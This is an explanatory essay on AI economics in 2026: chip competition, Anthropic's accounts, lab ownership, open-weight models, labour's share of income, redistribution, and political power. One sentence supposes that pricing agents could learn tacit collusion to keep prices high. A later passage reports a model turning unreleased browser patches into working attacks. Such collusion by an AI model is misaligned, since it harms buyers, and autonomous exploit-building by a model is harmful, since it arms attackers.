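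Nvidia's lead is being challenged. In late October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips, and Oracle became the first big cloud company besides Google to offer them, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Epoch AI measures compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems need, in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in a single quarter of 2026. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million. Competition may well take some of Nvidia's profit, but TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips.

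The five companies in the table increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amazon's cloud business made about $18 billion of operating profit on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Amazon as a whole had a negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, as Parekh (2026) notes in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*. A company can report a profit while its cash flow is negative because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, although the company pays for it upfront. The reported profit is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how long the chips will stay useful. Leading chips since 2017 have typically been used to train frontier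 models for about four years after their release.

Applications are the easiest layer to enter, and the model companies have entered it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all sell coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. A small firm that sells a coding product may therefore buy its most important input from a direct competitor. Its main protection is that it can switch to another model company's model.

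### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic filed its accounts with American regulators in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the three months to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

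Anthropic may still be capturing some of the value its systems create, despite the loss. Its costs included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and staff pay in shares, it had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is an even poorer measure of the business. Most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. That charge grew because the notes had become more valuable.

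The accounts also don't show what customers gained, so they can't be used to estimate Anthropic's share of the surplus. Suppose Anthropic's adjusted costs of about $14.5 billion were the full cost of the service. If the work was worth $34 billion to customers, twice the $17 billion they paid, the surplus over cost was $19.5 billion and Anthropic captured 13% of it. If the work was worth ten times what they paid, Anthropic captured 1.6%.

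The accounts are better evidence about how Anthropic spends its revenue. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, or about 59 cents of every dollar of revenue. If its suppliers earned the same margin as Amazon's cloud business, they made about $3.9 billion in profit from Anthropic, more than Anthropic's own adjusted profit. Amazon's cloud business also sells many things besides AI, so its margin may be a poor guide. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute it had to rent at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts.

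Anthropic has signed long contracts that commit it to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments outside that total. At the third quarter's pace, $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue. None of these commitments counted as a cost in that quarter. If revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic will have secured scarce capacity at a good price. If competitors force its prices down, it will still owe its suppliers the money, and they will have captured the value in advance.

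So far, price competition has cost Anthropic little. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and some customers probably bought more because of the lower prices.

Revenue comparisons between AI laboratories need care because the laboratories have counted sales through cloud companies differently. When a cloud company resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and then pays the cloud company a share. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the price when a cloud company resold its models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

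### Who owns the laboratories

Unlike Rockefeller and Ford, most of the people who run the leading AI laboratories don't own a large part of a very large company. The compute figures below are the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of them could be off by a third or more.

| Laboratory | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100s | Main owners | Founders' stakes |
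|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft about 27%, a nonprofit foundation about 26%, staff and other investors the rest | Altman: none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Google's two founders have just over half of Alphabet's votes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Staff and investors, including Amazon and Google | About 2% for each of seven founders |
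| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Zuckerberg: about 13% of Meta's shares and 61% of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Musk: about half of SpaceX |

OpenAI's ownership figures date from its restructuring in October 2025, and new investors have probably diluted those stakes since. The figure for Anthropic's founders is a *Forbes* estimate from 2025, and those for Meta and Alphabet come from the companies' 2025 statements to shareholders.

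A founder with 2% of Anthropic would need the company to be worth about $24 trillion to have a fortune equal to 1.5% of American GDP, as Rockefeller did. Musk could reach that share with a far smaller company. So even if AI companies capture a lot of value, the largest personal fortunes may go to people who already controlled an older company and added an AI lab to it.

### Compute, data and AI that does research

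Leading laboratories spend heavily to stay ahead. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Very few newcomers could pay that. But the top laboratories probably don't control most of the world's AI compute yet, according to Epoch AI, so a rich newcomer could in principle rent what it needs. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own laboratory.

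Renting compute may get harder. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. In a shortage, owners of compute can raise prices, and laboratories with long contracts would have an advantage over those without.

More compute doesn't guarantee the best model. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The previous best was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The lead lasted about a week. On 17 November Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newest model had roughly matched it. Anthropic's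 compute had grown a lot during the year, so its position relative to OpenAI may have improved by then.

AI that speeds up AI research could change this. If copies of a model do most of the research, a laboratory with twice the compute can run twice as many of them, and Buterin's worry that a leader will pull away becomes more realistic. In October 2026 the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That can't last long, because a year of monthly doubling would multiply it by about 4,000. The figure measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much faster the research goes. OpenAI's rivals also have coding agents, so all the companies could speed up together.

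User data are currently the weakest of these advantages, for the reasons Goldstein and Salib give. That could change as agents take on whole jobs, such as processing insurance claims.

### Cheap models and downloadable ones

Competition is fierce among cheap AI models. Meta released a small model called Muse Ember on 9 November 2026. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis compared it with its rivals on an index that combines many tests.

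| Model | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 |

Ember and Haiku cost the same per token, so Ember must be cheaper because it uses fewer tokens per task. It also has much less factual knowledge. It answered 21% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 35% for Haiku, and declined to answer most of the questions.

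Competition has made older AI abilities very cheap, but newer, better models still sell at much higher prices. Muse Wonder scores eight points higher than Ember and costs about 50 times as much, and Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, put a different kind of pressure on prices, because any cloud company can offer them. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Few people could run it at home, because a model that size takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory even with heavy compression.

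Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If a customer can check the results for free and try again after a failure, each successful task costs seven to eight times as much with Claude as with Ergo. Amazon can afford to give a model away because it earns money when people rent its computers to run one, so cheap models probably help its main AI business.

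Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its capability index. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the lag on private tests may be closer to what customers experience.

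Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the companies behind them earn little. China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their models still hold down American companies' prices. If these firms ran out of money or stopped releasing their weights, the American companies would have more room to raise prices.

### A rival six months behind

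Suppose a leading model does work worth $100 a month to a customer, and the best model of six months ago would do work worth $75. Running either model costs $20 a month, the customer can switch for free, and a rival will sell at cost if it has to. This example leaves out research costs, which are discussed later.

If the rival's model is equally good, the two companies undercut each other until the price falls to $20. The customer then gets the whole $80 surplus, and the leader captures none of it.

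If the rival is six months behind, the customer can pay it $20 and come out $55 ahead. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge up to $45. It makes $25, or 31% of the surplus. If $v_0$ is the value of the leader's model, $v_6$ the value of the one from six months ago and $c$ the cost of running either,

$$\text{captured share} = \frac{v_0 - v_6}{v_0 - c}$$

Invented values for other kinds of work put numbers on the earlier contrast between summarising emails and finding software flaws.

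| Type of work | Value of the six-month-old model's work | Leader's price | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising emails | $98 | $22 | 3% |
| Average office work | $75 | $45 | 31% |
| Finding flaws in software before attackers do | $30 | $90 | 88% |

A single figure for the lag therefore can't settle the dispute between the competition view and its critics.

If the leader also spends $15 per customer each month on research for its next model, its profit on average office work drops from $25 to $10, and the share it captures drops to 15% of the remaining surplus. Two equal companies with the same research spending would each lose $15 per customer, which is why Goldstein and Salib think a little market power is useful.

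The example probably overstates the leader's share in late 2026, because the nearest rival was usually another closed laboratory rather than an open-weight one. Fable 5.2's initial five-point lead is worth about two and a half months at the rate Epoch AI found for open models. But switching isn't free in practice. If moving to an equal rival costs a customer $15 a month in staff time and mistakes, the current supplier can charge $15 more than the rival and keep 19% of the surplus even with no lead.

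### Large firms, small firms and agents

Companies that only use AI may also benefit very unequally. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, so money could buy a kind of advantage that it couldn't buy with earlier software.

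Large firms could benefit because their private data make their agents better, which attracts more customers and produces more data. They can also afford to run far more agents at once, to automate their own operations or to try many solutions to a problem in parallel. Small firms could benefit because a capable agent can do work that they could never have hired staff to do. A startup with three people might use agents for its accounting, legal work and customer support, which lowers the cost of entering a market.

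Prices in November 2026 fit both views. For $1,400, a firm could have Muse Ember do 10,000 of Artificial Analysis' test tasks, or have Muse Wonder do about 200. A small firm can easily afford Muse Ember, but only a rich one can use Muse Wonder for everything. The best agents may also stay scarce for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, which is at most about one for every 48 people. Billions of agents could run if they used efficient open models.

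Much depends on whether firms use agents to produce things or to beat one another. A bakery that uses a mediocre agent to order flour is hardly worse off because a supermarket has a better one. But if the bakery's agent negotiates rent with the landlord's agent, the slightly better negotiator may take most of what is at stake, like the runner in Graham's example who wins a race by a hundredth of a second. Sharp and colleagues also worry that pricing agents could learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement between sellers, though they note that buyers' agents could compare offers and flag deceptive ones.

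Copies of the same agent tend to produce overlapping work, so the thousandth may add very little. Several varied, cheap agents can sometimes do better than one expensive one. All of this is still mostly reasoning about what could happen. The studies in which weaker workers gained the most from AI looked at people using it as a tool, and the same may not hold for agents that run a whole process without people.

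### Forcing the technology to spread

In *Balance of power*, Buterin proposes that governments make technology spread rather than wait for competitors to catch up. His examples are the European rule that gave most phones the same charging socket and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also supports products that plug into a dominant company's service without its permission, such as an independent app for reading a social network. His most ambitious idea is to tax products according to how closed they are, with no tax for a company that shares its technology with the world.

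Interoperability rules would reduce switching costs. If customers could move their records, instructions and connections to other software from one AI supplier to another in an afternoon, the extra $15 in the example would disappear. The $25 that the leader earns from a better model would remain. That seems reasonable, since the $25 pays for research and the $15 pays for nothing useful.

The tax would work less well at a low rate. Suppose closed models pay 10% of their revenue and the rival's model is open. On email summaries, the leader charges $22 and makes a $2 profit, so a $2.20 tax would wipe out the profit and it might as well release the model. On finding software flaws, it charges $90 and makes a $70 profit, so it would pay the $9 tax to stay closed. A low tax would therefore mostly open up models that weren't earning much. The rate would have to be about 78% to wipe out the leader's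 profit on finding software flaws.

A rate that high could stop companies from developing such models at all. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) describe the general problem in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever paid to produce it gets nothing back. Governments have repeatedly strengthened patents and copyrights when copying got cheaper. Vincent and colleagues are mainly concerned about the journalists, researchers and artists whose work AI companies train on. They want these groups to bargain collectively for payment, which would move part of the surplus to suppliers who now get very little of it.

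A law requiring companies to release their models' weights could do less damage to incentives if it allowed a delay. If the deadline were a year after launch, companies would lose little, but the law would also achieve little, because open-weight models usually catch up sooner than that. A one-month deadline would spread the technology much faster, but few investors would pay billions for such a short lead.

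Security is a harder problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Researchers at Epoch AI gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers ran the tests offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome. Still, a law that forced companies to release stronger models would give criminals the same abilities sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. Buterin accepts some of that risk and also wants heavy investment in defensive technology. Interoperability rules carry much less of this risk, since customers can switch suppliers without anyone publishing a model.

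Even if AI models were free, the hardware that runs them would remain concentrated. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models will spread power much if people need capital to profit from them, and Sharp and colleagues likewise expect well-resourced users to gain most. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If a government opened every leading model, AI prices would probably fall, but most businesses would still have to rent computers to run the models. Part of what the laboratories now earn would then go to data centre owners and chipmakers.

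## Whether people who live by work keep a share of income

People who own no shares in data centres or chipmakers can still benefit financially from AI as long as employers need their work. How much employers need it depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

### How easily machines have replaced people so far

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. At any value below 1, capital's share of income falls as owners add machines. In the earlier example, capital started with 33% of income and then grew a hundredfold. Its share would end up at about 20% with an elasticity of 0.87 and below 1% with 0.45.

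The true elasticity of substitution between capital and labor may be lower still. The Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* gives an average of 0.9 for 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. But economists are more likely to publish positive and statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5, and also adjusting for research methods lowers it to 0.3.

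These estimates come from economies in which nearly every machine needed somebody to run it. If a taxi firm has ten cars and ten drivers, an eleventh car earns nothing without an eleventh driver, so an economist studying the firm would find an elasticity close to zero. Once the cars drive themselves, the eleventh earns about as much as the tenth, which the economist could not have predicted from decades of data on the old fleet.

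Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate two kinds of substitution that the older estimates combine. Machines are a poor substitute for instructions, since every car needs a driver of some sort, but AI can replace people as the source of those instructions. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between machines and instructions always stays below 1, yet workers lose nearly their whole share of income if AI can supply every kind of instruction. They keep a substantial share if people have to supply even some of the essential instructions. A low elasticity in the historical data is therefore compatible with both outcomes.

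### The labour share in 2026

American workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Roughly nine of the 13 points were therefore lost before people began using chatbots at work.

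The quarterly index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that workers' share of income fell by about 0.9 points over the latest year. Revisions can be nearly as large. The first published figure for the second quarter was 52.8%, and the revised index implies about 53.4%. Average hourly pay still rose 1.0% after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1%.

A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all American income, also reached a record low of 49.6% in the third quarter. 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure is lower partly because it counts none of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

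The substitution estimates alone don't explain the long decline in the labour share. With an elasticity below 1, a growing stock of machines should have raised the share, so something else must have pushed it down, such as inventions that let machines take over tasks, or firms with enough market power to charge more. Research cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) attributes much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and higher markups. But rising home values can't explain much of the labour share's fall to 53.0%, because that series leaves out owner-occupied housing.

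### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The gap had grown to about 19% in the paper's August 2026 revision, according to Quasa's *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026).

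This gap is relative, so if employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at 89. The revised analysis only describes the pattern, so AI may not have caused all of it. It finds no widespread job loss across the economy.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. Employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25% below trend, against 7% in other occupations, but wages did not change. The firms were too small to noticeably affect total Danish employment.

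The pattern is similar in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen most in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

One American study fits this picture less well. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This could still be consistent with the earlier findings if graduates who would once have become programmers took other work.

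The other study, Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), finds lower pay instead of fewer jobs. It uses records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify occupations where workers actually use AI. Real wage growth in these occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, and by 24.3% for service workers, with no detectable effect on employment. Top earners had no measurable loss. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo. Their result conflicts with the Danish and ADP data, in which employment changed but pay mostly did not.

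They put the lost pay at $28 billion a year or more. Even if all of it had been lost within the past year, it would equal only about an eighth of the latest fall in the labour share, which is worth some $210 billion a year. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

### Narrower gaps between workers, wider gaps with owners

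In well-defined tasks, AI has so far tended to help the weakest workers most, whereas Altman and Graham expect better tools to favour the best operator. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises two studies that found this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved most, while the best became only slightly faster and in some cases did slightly worse work. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 graduates writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT, which cut the time needed by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Those who started out worst gained most.

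Running a business is less well defined than customer support, and AI advice can widen the gaps between business owners. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser and the rest a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well did roughly 15 to 20% better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8 to 10% worse. A support agent has little to judge when an assistant suggests the next sentence, but someone who asks how to save a failing shop has to know which suggestions to ignore. Altman and Graham mostly have work like running a business in mind.

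The gap between workers can shrink without workers as a group gaining on owners. Suppose a support firm earns $10 per case and employs one novice and one expert. It then rents an AI assistant that makes the novice 30% faster and doesn't help the expert.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's cases | 20 | 26 |
| Expert's cases | 30 | 30 |
| Novice's pay | $120 | $130 |
| Expert's pay | $180 | $160 |
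| Cost of the assistant | $0 | $10 |
| Owner's profit | $200 | $260 |

The expert used to earn 50% more than the novice and now earns 23% more. The expert's pay falls because a novice with the assistant can do the job nearly as well. Workers' share of the firm's revenue also falls, from 60% to 52%. If every support firm can rent the same assistant, competition pushes the price of a case down to about $8.90, and the extra $60 goes to customers instead of the owner, but the expert is still worse off.

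Freelancers in occupations exposed to AI text and image tools lost both work and income after the tools came out, according to a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that Marciniak describes. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the top freelancers may have lost the most. If so, inequality among freelancers fell only because the successful ones became poorer.

Barr was more hopeful in July 2026. He said in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) that AI could make workers more productive and might help people on low and middle incomes most. The customer-support study supports him on productivity. Whether the extra output raises pay depends on how easily workers could change employers, and a skill that comes with rented software gives them little to bargain with.

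### Why cheap machines can leave more for workers

Automation can also raise the labour share, provided people are still needed for something. Farming employed 80 to 90% of American workers before machines and employs under 2% now. Real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and the makers of combine harvesters receive only a tiny part of that income. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) attributes this to prices. Farm machines are so productive that a pound of corn costs only about 10 cents at the farm. A pound of corn chips costs $4, and most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, which still need many people. Similarly, business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP, even though computers are everywhere.

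Suppose a hospital visit takes an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing, and each costs $50 in wages. An AI system then takes over the diagnosis.

| Who does the diagnosis | Cost of a visit | Share that goes to workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for $50 | $100 | 100% |
| AI, for $45 | $95 | 53% |
| AI, for $1 | $51 | 98% |

The nurse is better off with the $1 system, because an hour's pay buys almost a whole visit instead of half of one. So workers have most to fear from AI that is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it replaces them without lowering prices much.

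The diagnosticians have to find other work, and if many of them become nurses, nurses' pay will fall. The argument also depends on competition. If only one company has a good diagnostic system, it can charge $45 for something that costs it $1, and workers end up in the second row of the table however good the system is. The essay also makes the historical record sound more reassuring than it is, because the essay puts labour's share of American income at about two-thirds, well above both official figures for 2026.

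This argument depends on nursing still requiring people. If robots can do it too, no necessary work remains for people and, by the essay's own account, the owners of the machines would receive nearly all the income.

### Whether people will pay for a human

Even then, some people might want a human nurse. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell shows how a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. Let $K$ be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and $L$ the quantity of human services, and suppose that people's satisfaction is

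$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

People with these tastes don't need human services at all. The first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much to them as the first bit of human services, and human services can add at most 1 unit of satisfaction, against 10 for machine-made goods. But each extra bit of either kind adds less than the one before, and only the supply of machine-made goods keeps multiplying.

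Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is $10e^{-K}$ for machine-made goods and $e^{-L}$ for human services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives total spending, so

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{L\,e^{-L}}{L\,e^{-L} + 10K\,e^{-K}}$$

With human services fixed at one unit per person, the labour share changes as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
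| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

At ten units, people have so many machine-made goods that extra ones are worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly all their money on concerts, matches and human company. Rich people shift their spending this way first. At the prices that go with five units, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them.

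Trammell raises several objections to his own model and thinks that together they probably defeat it. The most important is that machines will also invent new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend everything on singers. Instead, new goods such as cars and smartphones appeared, and people now spend money on those. In the formula, new goods raise the ceiling of 10 and make people slower to tire of what machines produce. If the machine-made part becomes $100(1-e^{-K/10})$ by the time there are ten units per person, the labour share is 1% instead of 99%.

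Time also limits demand for human services, because watching a human musician takes an evening that could go to something else. If the concert is worth 1 to people and an evening of machine-made entertainment is worth 1.3, nobody goes to the concert even if it is free. Trammell expects the same to happen with human taxi drivers once robot cars come with a robot to carry the bags.

Some machine services may also stay valuable however plentiful they become, because their value depends on having more of them than an opponent. If both sides in a lawsuit double their AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but a side that cut back alone would be at a disadvantage. The same applies to armies and cybersecurity. Very rich people might also prefer to compete over who owns the most, and would then keep buying machines instead of hiring people such as singers.

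A study by Hubmer, which Trammell discusses, comes closest to a historical test. Richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, as the model predicts, and capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised the labour share in recent decades, but it fell because people kept finding new uses for machines. This is reasonable evidence for Trammell's conclusion that a taste for human work will slow the decline without reversing it, although it comes from a period when machines could not yet work without people.

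Even a high labour share might not help most workers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP today, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. If the sector grew to half the economy, a few performers could collect most of the money, because broadcasting lets one singer reach a mass audience, as television did for entertainers in the 1950s. Care, teaching and companionship would spread income much more widely, because each worker can serve only a limited number of people.

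### Taxes, public stakes and transfers

If wages shrink, governments lose revenue just as more people need support. Wossnig notes that across rich countries, taxes take about a third of what it costs to employ someone, and that governments tax the profits that replace those wages much more lightly.

Growiec and colleagues compared the main proposals for a fully automated economy. Some would tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, which is a regular, unconditional payment. Others would provide universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in capital.

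Suppose ten people live in an economy with 90 units of capital income and 10 of wages. Each earns 1 in wages, and one owns all the capital. With a 50% tax on capital income, shared out equally, the owner ends up with 50.5 and everyone else with 5.5. If a public fund instead holds half the shares and pays its dividends out equally, the incomes are the same. But with the fund, the owner has only half the shares instead of all, which matters if ownership brings power.

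| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Public stakes | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, or permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land and energy, or on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use | Unchanged | Unchanged |

All the taxes in the table pay for a basic income. The model gives only the direction of each effect, so it can't show how high a tax would have to be.

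Public stakes also have the advantage of growing with the economy. A fixed basic income of $15,000 a year, by contrast, is now about a sixth of American output per person, but would be only about 1% after twenty years if output doubled every five. Governments could link the payment to capital income instead, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against that. People must not be able to sell their stakes, however, or those short of money will do so and ownership will become concentrated again.

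A wealth tax with higher rates for larger fortunes could make ownership less unequal over time. If the largest fortunes grow by 20% a year and the economy by 15%, an annual tax of about 4% on those fortunes keeps them from growing faster than the economy. In Wossnig's simulation, wealth taxes cut the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15, while income taxes and a basic income hardly changed it. That is well below the 0.25 that Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues found among hunter-gatherers, which is a reason to distrust the size of the effect. The simulation also assumes that a 2% wealth tax would drive only about 4% of household shareholdings abroad.

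Owners might move far more than that once production no longer needs local workers. If capital earns 10% a year, and one country taxes the income at 50% while its neighbour taxes it at 10%, someone with $1 billion saves $40 million a year by moving. Each country then has a reason to undercut the others, and a tax they would all like to collect may survive only if they agree on a minimum rate. Land can't move, but it earns too little for a land tax to replace most other taxes. Requiring companies to buy a permit before they build a data centre or robot makes evasion harder, though they could still build in a country that doesn't require one.

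A consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax and could work well while AI is still spreading. But an owner who earns $1 billion and spends $20 million pays only $4 million at a rate of 20%, and the rest of the fortune keeps growing.

American politicians and executives spent much of 2026 arguing about taxes on tokens or on AI revenue. Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. If all of Anthropic's revenue had counted, it would have owed about $510 million for the third quarter, or less than $2 for each American adult. A tax per token would also be easy to reduce, because AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could use fewer, larger ones.

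Growiec and colleagues think that a tax on AI use would help at first but lose its effect as software becomes abundant and income moves to the computers and robots that run it. In Wossnig's model, by contrast, AI companies collect a licence fee worth about an eighth of output for as long as the simulation runs. The results differ because of the models' assumptions about competition. If rivals can copy the best AI systems, software will earn little profit to tax, and governments should tax the hardware. If they can't, a tax on hardware alone will miss much of the gain.

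In Wossnig's model, countries that import AI have a harder time taxing its owners. The United States could tax the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic because many of them live there. A British wealth tax would not reach them, so Britain would have to tax the fees for AI as they leave the country, and the American government might well object.

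## Whether owning AI gives control over people and governments

A government can tax the owners of AI only if it can make them obey. It usually can, because even the richest owners have needed workers, courts and the protection of the state. Rulers have also needed people, and automation could change how many they need.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball used to advise the White House on AI and now runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he argues that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund both. Owners need workers, and any of these groups can refuse to cooperate.

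| Whom rulers and owners need | What they can do by refusing | What might replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Stop production | AI systems and robots |
| Soldiers and police | Leave orders unenforced | Armed drones and other autonomous weapons |
| Officials | Delay a policy or expose it | AI systems that handle cases and draft rules |
| Taxpayers | Starve the treasury | Taxes on data centres and AI companies |

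If a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers' pay and spending, a strike by half of them costs it up to 40% of its revenue. If AI companies pay nearly all the tax and workers pay only 5%, the same strike costs it up to 2.5%. The government then has a much stronger financial reason to please the companies than to please the workers. Ball thinks people could lose their influence in this way while elections went on as usual. 80,000 Hours points out that people without any political power could still live better than the richest people do today, if those in charge allowed it.

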